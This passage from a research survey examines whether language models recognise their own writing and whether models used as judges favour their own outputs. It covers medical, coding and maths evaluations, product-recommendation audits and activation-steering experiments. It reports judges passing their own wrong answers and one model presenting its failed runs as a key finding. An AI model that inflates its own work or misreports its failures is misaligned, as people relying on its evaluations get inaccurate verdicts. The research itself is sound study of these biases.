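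The design had an 80% chance of detecting a self-preference of 3.4 points, so a smaller one may exist. It provides very little evidence on whether models favour text from other models by the same maker, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared one. Those two favoured each other's text 2.2 points less than expected. The models are old, and Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI. Even so, the contrast in size is hard to dismiss, because on GPT-4's product descriptions the gap between model and human judges was 41 to 59 points, about nine to thirteen times the upper end of the interval for self-preference.

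Żatuchin applied the same method to results that Tan and colleagues published in 2024 and did find a difference. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. On a measure of how far an answer leaned towards the model-written passage, models averaged 0.595 for their own passages, 0.555 for passages by another model in their family and 0.393 for passages from the other family. Most of the advantage extended to the whole family. It can also be explained without authorship, because a passage that a model writes from memory tends to contain what the model would have answered anyway. The product descriptions avoid this problem because the person and the model worked from the same facts.

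### Recommending products and services

Researchers can more easily study whether a model favours its maker when the options are named products. Popularity can then confound the results, because the model's training data covers some companies far more than others.

*The Invisible Hand* (2025) looks for such a bias in computer code. A program that translates speech or stores files often relies on a company's paid service, and whoever writes the code chooses the company. The paper tracks which providers' services models use in the code they generate, and examines cases in which a model modifying existing code switched it to another provider. A user who wanted a small change could become a different company's customer without noticing.

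A model could make these choices without any loyalty. If most public code for a task uses one company's service, a model trained on that code will tend to use it too. *The Invisible Hand* compares the providers that models use in code with the same models' rankings of providers from their own knowledge, but popularity can shape both. A better test for favouritism would compare models from different makers. If GPT and Claude use Google's services as often as Gemini does, popularity is enough to explain Gemini's choices. If Gemini uses them more often than the others do, that would be suspicious, though Google may also train Gemini on more examples of its own services.

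Betley and colleagues found that Claude leaned towards its maker, but GPT and Gemini did not lean towards theirs. This is informative because popularity common to everyone's training text would have pushed all three the same way. The result doesn't show that Claude's knowledge of its name caused the lean, since Anthropic could have separately trained Claude to think well of the company.

According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, most earlier research on models as shopping assistants used researcher-designed queries sent through APIs rather than the products consumers use. An API request may not include a system prompt that names the model, so an API audit might find no favouritism even if the app gives customers slanted advice. The paper also describes the popularity bias measured in earlier studies as sometimes limited, so an auditor can't assume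 that a model recommended a product because it is popular. Phones would make a good test because Google sells both Gemini and the Pixel. An auditor could give Gemini and ChatGPT the same requests and measure how much more often Gemini recommends a Pixel.

### Professional work

Epoch AI, a research group, tests recent models on its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. On tasks like these, a model that preferred its own output to a better human version would show harmful self-preference.

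Such a choice would imply different things about identity depending on what the model could see. If its draft were still in the conversation, the model would see that it was the author, whereas in a fresh context it would have only the style and content to go on. In either case, it might pick the worse piece because it missed that piece's flaws.

Epoch's previous round gives some reason to take that last possibility seriously. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, with one try per task and about the context a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style,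 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. A model that mistakes its own error for a discovery will probably overrate the report containing it, even if it believes someone else wrote the report.

### Why audits cannot isolate the model's name

A job applicant who misses an interview because a model preferred machine-written prose is harmed as much as one who misses it because the model recognised its own work. Audits can detect this harm in current products, which a word-pairing task cannot, but an employer needs to know the cause to fix it. Deleting the model's name from the prompt will not help if the model is responding to style, though it might help with product advice if the model is responding to its maker's name.

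Outside researchers can't settle this by auditing an app, because they can't edit its system prompt. They can add or remove the model's name through the API, but then they aren't testing the product customers use. Claude is a partial exception because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps. A researcher could send a few hundred requests for advice through the API with the published prompt, then repeat them with only the statements of Claude's identity removed from the prompt.

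## Tests of whether models recognise their own writing

The audits did not establish whether a judge that favours its own summaries recognises them as its own or just prefers that kind of prose. Researchers have tested recognition directly by showing models text and asking whether they wrote it. Accuracy ranges from near-perfect to worse than guessing, and much of the variation comes from how the researchers ask.

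### How the tests work

In a pair test, the model reads two texts written for the same request and says which one it wrote. Guessing scores 50%. In a single-text test, it reads one text and says whether the text is its own. A third format asks which of several listed models wrote a text, and guessing among ten candidates scores 10%. The fourth is based on the security questions that banks use to identify customers. A model writes a question whose answer should identify it, several models including the first answer it in fresh contexts, and the first model has to pick out its own answer.

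Accuracy scores are easy to misread when a model judges texts one at a time. Suppose ten models write 100 texts each and one of them judges all 1,000. Only 100 are its own, so it can score 90% by always answering "not mine". A model that correctly classifies 80% of its own texts and 80% of the others scores lower, at 80%, even though it can clearly recognise its own writing.

For this reason researchers also report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are true) with recall (the share of its own texts that it claims):

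F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example, a model that never labels a text as its own has an F1 score of 0%, one that labels all 1,000 as its own has 18%, and the model that is right 80% of the time has 44%.

Tests can also measure a model's confidence. Panickssery and colleagues asked models whether they had written a given summary, then compared the probability each gave to "yes" for its own summaries and for those by others. GPT-4 beat chance by this measure, although it almost never said that a text was its own, so counting its yes and no answers would have shown very little.

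### Results from before 2025

The early findings are dated because they concern models that developers have since replaced. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with no training for the task, all picked their own news summaries out of pairs more than half the time. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. All three did best when the other summary was written by a person. Llama 2 couldn't tell its own summaries from either GPT model's, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's.

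A weak model might fail to recognise its own writing beside a strong model's because it picks the text it thinks is better. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with the security-question format in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They had ten models write 500 questions each, such as a request to choose any entity and describe three of its unique powers, and removed answers that named a model or its maker. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. A model that saw no difference would have scored 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently saw one and took the better answer to be its own. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

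Some models picked out their own answers to certain questions over 90% of the time, often because those answers had a distinctive opening, contained a refusal or were formatted unusually. The models did no better on questions they had written themselves. Davidson and colleagues concluded that none of the ten models could consistently recognise itself.

Length can mislead in the same way as quality. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024), the chat version of Llama 3 8B did surprisingly well on pairs of texts, but its own texts were usually longer. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's, but mostly could no longer tell it from other chat models'.

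Laine and colleagues (2024) used a harder task in *Me, Myself, and AI*. The model continued a passage that a person had written, then had to tell its own continuation from the person's. Several larger models beat chance, but Llama 2 7B didn't. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused the task in *AwarenessBench*. People scored 100% in a pilot, which suggests that the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart.

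### Ten models judging one another

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 1,000 texts, once with texts of about 100 words and once with texts of about 500. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote stories, technical explanations and opinion essays.

Most of the models scored below 90% on single texts. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, which should have contained more clues. One model scored 11.4% on the long texts, about what it would get by saying it had written all of them. No model reached an F1 of 30%. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts.

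The models also had to name the author from a list of all ten, and they were right 10% to 11% of the time. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their guesses about short texts and 97.7% of those about long ones, although these two families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, models often linked good writing with these families. GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author of a text it had written, because its training text was older than its release: "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real."

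### The same models in different formats

Studies are hard to compare when their models, texts and formats all differ. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models the same texts in several formats. The texts were summaries, chat replies, answers to safety-related questions and computer code. Some formats placed them inside the user's message, and others presented them as the assistant's earlier turns.

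When shown pairs of texts in the user's message, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified their own writing about 80% of the time or more for all four kinds of text. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance on several kinds. When shown a single text, most models scored close to chance.

Quality again explained a good part of this. The researchers measured each model's strength by its score on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In pair tests where the texts appeared in the user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Arena points by which the judge outscored the other writer. How often a model preferred its own text in a pair was also closely correlated with how often it recognised that text.

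St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would be against a writer with the same Arena score, to remove the effect of strength. The table gives some of their estimates. The single-text scores count the model's own texts and other texts equally, so chance is 0.5 in every column.

| Model | Pair, in user's message | Single text, in user's message | Pair, as assistant's turns | Single text, as assistant's turn |
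|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.722 | 0.615 | 0.792 | 0.544 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.691 | 0.524 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 0.784 | 0.514 | 0.719 | 0.517 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.530 | 0.601 | 0.524 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.515 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.497 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.440 | 0.459 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Average of all models tested | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.598 | 0.516 |

When shown two texts, most models identify their own more often than chance, but usually not by much. Qwen is one of the best with two texts but close to guessing with one, while GPT-4.1 does better with one. A developer who tested a judge in only one format could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how well it recognises its own writing in another.

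The estimates may still overstate how well the models recognise their own writing. An Arena score averages many people's votes on many tasks, so two models with equal scores may not write equally good summaries, especially by the judging model's standards. If Qwen prefers its own prose and labels whichever text it prefers as its own, it will score above 0.5 without recognising anything. The study also didn't control for the length or correctness of the texts.

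In a more recent test, a model has to find the part of its own story that another model has edited. Six frontier models did this better than chance in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues), but their accuracy depended heavily on which model had made the edit.

### The newest models can name the developer

The newest models are much better at identifying the source of a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The test showed a model one text at a time, without a list of candidates, and asked it to name the developer and model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

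A year earlier, the models in *Know Thyself?* had done no better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because naming a developer is easier than naming one of its models. Bai and colleagues counted GPT-4.1 as a wrong answer for a text by GPT-4.1 mini. But the models they tested guessed GPT or Claude almost every time, so they would also have failed to name Google as a developer. This suggests that models have probably improved too.

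Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right at most 35% of the time about texts from the other eight developers. Models usually attributed text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, and text by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. A Claude judge that favours text it attributes to Claude might therefore favour Kimi's too.

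The prompt did not ask the model whether it had written the text. To answer that question, the model would also have to know its own name and version.

### What happens inside the model

A model may encode who wrote a text even when its answer doesn't reflect this. Researchers can check this in models whose weights are public by reading the *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They can also change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

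Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts that Llama 3 8B had judged correctly, each with one text by the model and one by a person, and averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two. The result is a direction, a pattern that can be added to the activations or subtracted from them. Adding it in the middle layers made the model claim every text in the test as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny every one, regardless of who had written it. This also worked when they applied the direction only to the text the model was reading and not to its answer. Adding it in the layer where it worked best had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no question, so the direction isn't just a tendency to say yes.

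This is good evidence that the model represents authorship in some form and uses it to answer. The change doesn't make the answers more accurate, since it produces both true and false claims. Without it, the model was right on 52% to 66% of single texts, depending on the source.

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models that fail to recognise their own writing have the information they need, but don't use it in their answers. Three models with about eight billion parameters each averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy on single texts. The researchers then used labelled examples to identify the activation patterns associated with a model's own text and with text by people or other models. They compared each new text's activations with these patterns and edited the activations to produce the matching answer, which raised the averages to between 66% and 88%. However,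 the procedure itself classifies the text and makes the model give the corresponding answer. The result therefore shows that the activations differ by author, but not that the model could use this difference by itself.

*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) reports that a simple classifier that reads activations could almost perfectly distinguish news summaries by four small models from summaries by people. But the classifier never had to reject a summary by a different model, so it may have learned to detect machine-written text in general.

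In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model was more certain of the next word when reading its own answer than when reading any other model's. This difference was close to zero in the smallest models they tested, which had about two billion parameters, and largest in models with about 70 billion. It appeared without anyone asking the models who wrote each answer, so a model's predictions can reflect authorship even if the model would name the wrong author when asked.

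Models can also use a text's place in the conversation, rather than its style, to tell whether they wrote it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt, and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. In 13 of them, the activations distinguished the assistant's turn from the other two positions. Seven of those 13, and none of the other models, reliably said they had written the text in the assistant's turn. When the researchers edited six models to replace the part of the activations that marked the assistant's turn, these claims almost disappeared in all six. Leaving a draft in the assistant's turn therefore lets some judges identify it as their own, but many open models don't use that information when asked.

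### Comparing a text with an earlier intention

People usually know they said something because they remember meaning to say it, and there is some evidence that models do something similar within a conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about the word in the next turn, Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the activation pattern for that word to the part of the conversation before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The reply was the same both times, so Claude's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state.

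G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone else had supplied that opening. It usually reported that someone had. When they replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a request to describe haggis, it stopped reporting this, even if they made the change after the model had finished its answer. The effect did not depend on how surprising the text was to the model, so detecting a supplied opening seems to be separate from the greater certainty that models show with their own writing.

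Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. They are also of little use to a judge working in a fresh context, which holds no trace of what the model intended when it wrote the text. The judge could still compare the text with what it would have written, but then it would be relying on its general habits, as in the other tests. Introspection matters more when a model reviews its work in the same conversation where it produced it.

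### Telling styles apart and knowing which one is yours

Some of the papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. At equal strength, Claude Opus 4.1 was right about 61.5% of single texts, one of the best scores in the table's second column. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate on the 1,000 texts in *Know Thyself?*, where only one in ten is the model's own, its accuracy would be far below the 90% baseline and its F1 would be about 24%. Bai and colleagues would count that as a failure, while St. Amand and colleagues count it as recognition. The ability is too unreliable for deciding who wrote a given text, but it could still bias thousands of judgments.

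Researchers still disagree about what the successes mean. Ackerman and Panickssery distinguish true self-recognition from merely noticing that two sets of texts differ. In two of the datasets, the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had no chat training, detected a difference without recognising its own writing. Its texts were longer than the human ones, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else, so it did worse than it would have by ignoring length. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake when it claimed Claude's better answers as its own.

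Chat training seems to give a model the knowledge it needs to recognise its own writing, at least when it writes as the assistant its developer trained it to be. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people. It gave a probability of 0.89 to summaries it had written in character as a librarian, but 0.05 to those it had written as a pirate, so it was recognising the assistant's usual voice.

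When a system prompt told the model that it was a pirate, it claimed the pirate's summaries as its own more readily than it did when given any other character. One line in a prompt can therefore change which texts a model identifies as its own. However, pirate speech is easy to recognise, and the experiment didn't test whether a GPT model told that it is Gemini would claim Gemini's prose.

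## How judges treat their own work when no author is named

A judge can favour its own work even if it can't identify which work is its own. Researchers test for this by giving judges unlabelled work in a fresh context and comparing the verdicts with some outside standard. The measured bias depends heavily on the standard. Results from 2026 studies range from a clear bias in every judge to an average effect of almost exactly zero.

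### Measuring the bias

The simplest measure is a win rate, the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own, but it rises with the quality of the judge's answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* therefore relies mainly on *Answer Rank Bias*, which compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

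If the outside judges place Claude's answer at 4.2 on average and Claude places it third, the bias is 4.2 − 3 = +1.2.

When judges compare answers in pairs, their apparent bias also depends on how good their own model family's answers are. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from all four. No judge saw an answer it had written, so the study measures a preference for the judge's family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of its votes (a tie counts as half a vote) and other families' answers 46.0% on average, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, which looks like no bias. But Qwen wrote the best answers of the four and Yi the worst. The other three judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, so the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 points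 more than the other judges did.

Order effects can also hide a judge's preference for its own work. The judges in this study changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Awuni and colleagues count such pairs as ties. This avoids mistaking a habit of choosing the first answer for favouritism, but it also discards any real favouritism in those pairs. Their overall estimate of favouritism is 6.7 points. It rises to 21.1 points when they keep only the pairs with a consistent choice, though those pairs come disproportionately from the judges that answer order affects least.

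### Eight models judging medical answers

The medical study used 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to an online service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order and without names. The judges were also instructed not to infer which model had written an answer.

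On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did. The table gives the results for each judge, with the first two columns of numbers calculated from the reported win rates and biases.

| Judge | Own rank for its answers | Outside judges' rank | Answer Rank Bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
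| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

Most of Opus's wins are deserved, because the outside judges also ranked its answers near the top. Win rate ignores this, so it would make Opus look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models the least. Opus's rank bias also needs care, because the measure has a ceiling for the best models, which are also the most likely to be used as judges. An answer that the other judges place at 2.0 can rise by only one place, and Opus raised its own answers by nearly that much. Sol had much more room to raise its answers, and it ranked them close to first when the other judges put them in the middle of the list.

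The outside judges' own favouritism accounts for some of the 1.22 places. When a judge moves its own answer up, it pushes the other seven down, so outsiders rank every answer slightly lower than unbiased judges would. If all eight judges were equally biased, each would be moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places, and the other judges' favouritism would account for the remaining 0.15 or so.

Removing the five scoring criteria left the bias at +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions, so the judges weren't favouring their own answers just because those answers fit the criteria. Showing the authors' names made little difference either. The raw scores were less consistent. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the outside judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers, so it probably marked everyone harshly.

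The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations, where each model played the clinician in 200 cases. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 places whether the judges saw two, four, six or eight turns. Since it was already smaller at two turns, the length of the conversation can't explain the drop. The effect was possibly smaller because a single Mistral model played every patient, so less of each transcript was the judged model's own writing. Win rates can be a very misleading measure of this bias. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first of the eight models at two turns and last at eight, and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias stayed positive throughout.

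It is still unclear whether the favouritism is a mistake, because physicians had not finished their blinded review when the paper came out in September 2026. If the physicians ranked Sol's answers as highly as Sol did, the outside judges would be wrong. The study also has only one answer per model for each question and one ranking per judge, so it cannot show how much the answers or rankings would vary if repeated.

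### When the judge's own answer is wrong

When a task has a checkable answer, researchers can tell whether a judge was right to prefer its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Much of the self-preference was legitimate. When only one of two solutions to a maths problem was right and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, its own was the right one 96.6% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges.

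The harmful kind appears when the judge is wrong and the other model is right:

harmful self-preference rate = times the judge picks its own wrong answer ÷ times its answer is wrong and the other is right

For Qwen2.5 72B, this rate was 86% on the maths problems and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models generally made fewer mistakes but were more likely to favour their own answer when it was wrong.

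A high rate still doesn't prove that authorship matters. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may fail to spot a wrong solution whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control, which they call an evaluator quality baseline. They take a question that the judge got wrong and find other models that also got it wrong. The judge compares each of these wrong answers with the same right one, and the researchers calculate a surplus:

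surplus = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a surplus of 20.0 points. That result rests on only 20 problems because the model got so few wrong. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6% and other models' wrong answers 35.7%, a surplus of −5.1 points. Without that comparison, the 30.6% might also have been mistaken for self-preference.

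Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier lines of research, including the work of Chen and colleagues, the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues, and the open-ended tasks of *Beyond the Surface* (2025). For tasks without a checkable answer, other models decided which answer was worse. The paper describes its headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of the self-preference, but according to the introduction, the judges' uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it on average, which would leave about a tenth.

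The paper's main results table supports the introduction. In the 50 rows that don't involve news summaries, each covering one judge on one task, the control reduces self-preference by an average of 89.6%. Including the four news rows raises the average to 93.5%. Of all 54 results, 28 remain statistically significant.

This average understates the remaining bias for the judges that have it. In 20 rows the reduction is more than 100%, because the judge favored other models' wrong answers over its own, and these rows offset the ones where a bias remains. In the 28 significant rows the average reduction is about 75%, and the surplus ranges from 1 to 23 points. A large reduction was also to be expected, because a judge that guesses between two answers votes for its own half the time, and the control rightly removes all of those votes.

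The surplus tends to grow with the size of the model. On the multiple-choice questions, it rises steadily through the Qwen2.5 family:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for others' wrong answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| 7B | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| 14B | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 |
| 32B | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 |
| 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |

A judge could favour its own wrong answers because it believes their conclusions. If Qwen believes the answer is C, it will favour answers of C, and another model's wrong answer may be B. One of the paper's checks therefore uses only wrong answers that reach the same conclusion as the judge's. Averaged over the maths, multiple-choice and programming tasks, three of the eleven judges still favoured their own version by 8 to 13 points, and the other eight didn't. For those three, something in the reasoning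 or wording must matter as well as the final answer.

The control is weaker on tasks without checkable answers, such as summarizing news, because two summaries can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. GPT-4 had surpluses of about −18 and −23 points on the two sets of news summaries. These could reflect a difference in quality rather than a bias against itself, since the comparison summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's own.

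The two papers' results also differ on whether it helps to have the judge reason before its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length showed the least. With the control in place, the results are mixed. The surplus fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on the multiple-choice questions, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5 14B on the maths problems.

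Uncertainty on hard questions explains much of the harmful self-preference in these older models, but it cannot explain the medical results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which would give Opus a bias of about −2.5 and the Qwen models a bias of more than +2. Instead, Opus had a positive bias, the Qwen models had two of the smaller biases, and Sol ranked its own answers almost three places above the middle of the list.

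### Yes-or-no criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether twelve judges still favored their own work when they only had to decide whether it met each criterion in a detailed rubric. For 177 programming problems, they turned every hidden test into a criterion, so a judge had to work out whether a program would pass it. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed the failures of models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

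The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it judged the other models' programs accurately. It can't have wrongly passed more than 100% of its own failures, so a ratio of 20 means it wrongly passed at most about 5% of theirs. On easier criteria, such as whether a text contains commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and just two were clearly above 1.

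Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot than other models'. They grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges were right about them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, which makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation, though the ratio was zero in the easiest group. GPT-5 may still have blind spots of its own. Even without favoring its own work, a model that misses an error when writing a program may well miss it again when reading the program, even if the error is obvious to Claude. That would be a serious problem for anyone who has a model check its own code.

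The same study also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written grading criteria, and treated the majority verdict of five judges as correct. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, after adjusting for how generous it was to models in general. Llama 4 Maverick did not raise its own score. Judges favored themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, which suggests that judges disagree most where the standard is a matter of opinion.

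### Judging choices instead of prose

In all these studies, judges read something that a model wrote, so they see style and content together. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae and colleagues had ten models select sentences instead of writing them. Each model picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and did this 30 times. Every judge then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told who had made each selection. Although the wording was the same for every model, their choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the right model for 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% by guessing.

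In the raw scores, the judges seemed to favour their own selections on average. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others', and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. Nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that allows for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. With all ten judges included, the estimated average self-preference was 0.181 points, about the same as in the raw scores.

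Two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost everything the same scores. If such a judge gives every selection a 6 and the other judges give its own selections a 4, it appears to favour itself even though it treats all selections alike. Without these two judges, the average fell to +0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

The effect varies widely among judges. When Chae and colleagues let it differ from judge to judge, its standard deviation across the ten was 0.41 points, more than twice the average they had started with. They conclude that self-preference disappears, which is fair on average but probably not for every judge.

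Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found a similar spread with ordinary text. They paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored almost equally and counted how often each of 20 other models chose its own answer both when it came first and when it came second. The baseline was how often the same judge chose a given answer when it had written neither. Eight models favoured their own work, nine favoured other models' work and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19%, against 42%.

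"Equal" here means that GPT-5 and Gemini judged the answers equal. If those two rate Claude's answers higher than Claude does, Claude's ordinary ratings will look like bias against its own work. Still, an average over many judges is of little use to someone who has to choose one. Yang and colleagues also had the biased judges pick the better of two answers on each of five qualities, including accuracy and depth. The answer that won on most of them won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

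### Familiar wording

Why would a judge favour text that it doesn't know to be its own? One answer is that the text is easy for it to predict. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, which comes from the probabilities a model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as if four tokens were equally likely. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because the model generates text by selecting tokens to which it assigns high probability.

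*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) proposed that judges favour their own answers because they find them more predictable. Judges favoured low-perplexity answers, meaning those they found more predictable, more than human readers did, whether or not one of the two answers was their own. If so, a judge should also favour another model's text when it finds that text equally predictable.

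Awuni and colleagues provide some of the best support for the idea that judges favor text they find predictable. Answers from a judge's own family had an average log probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61%. They do not claim that predictability caused the preference. Training could separately make a model find certain text predictable and rate it highly, so the two would be correlated even if predictability had no influence on the verdict. They also measured predictability over only the first 400 characters of each answer.

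Other results suggest that familiarity explains only part of judges' preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to output length and the judge's ability to recognise its own work than to perplexity. Part of the family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured remained after they allowed for predictability.

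Chae and colleagues argue that their experiment also counts against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This argument is less convincing because every selection used sentences from the same list, in shuffled order, so a judge had little reason to find the wording of its own selections more predictable. The experiment fits the familiarity explanation quite well, because the preference vanished on average without the familiar wording.

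### Recognition and taste

A judge may recognise a text as its own and mark it up for that reason, which is the explanation closest to ordinary favouritism. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation between recognition and self-preference that fits this explanation, but the preference could also come first. GPT-3.5 tended to claim whichever answer it thought better, and a model that does this will seem to recognise the texts it prefers. In a study where no judge saw its own work, judges still favoured their own model family, so a judge needn't recognise a text as its own to favour it, though it might recognise the family. The newest models can usually name the developer when a text comes from an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, so the judges in the medical study may have known the developer despite being told not to guess the author.

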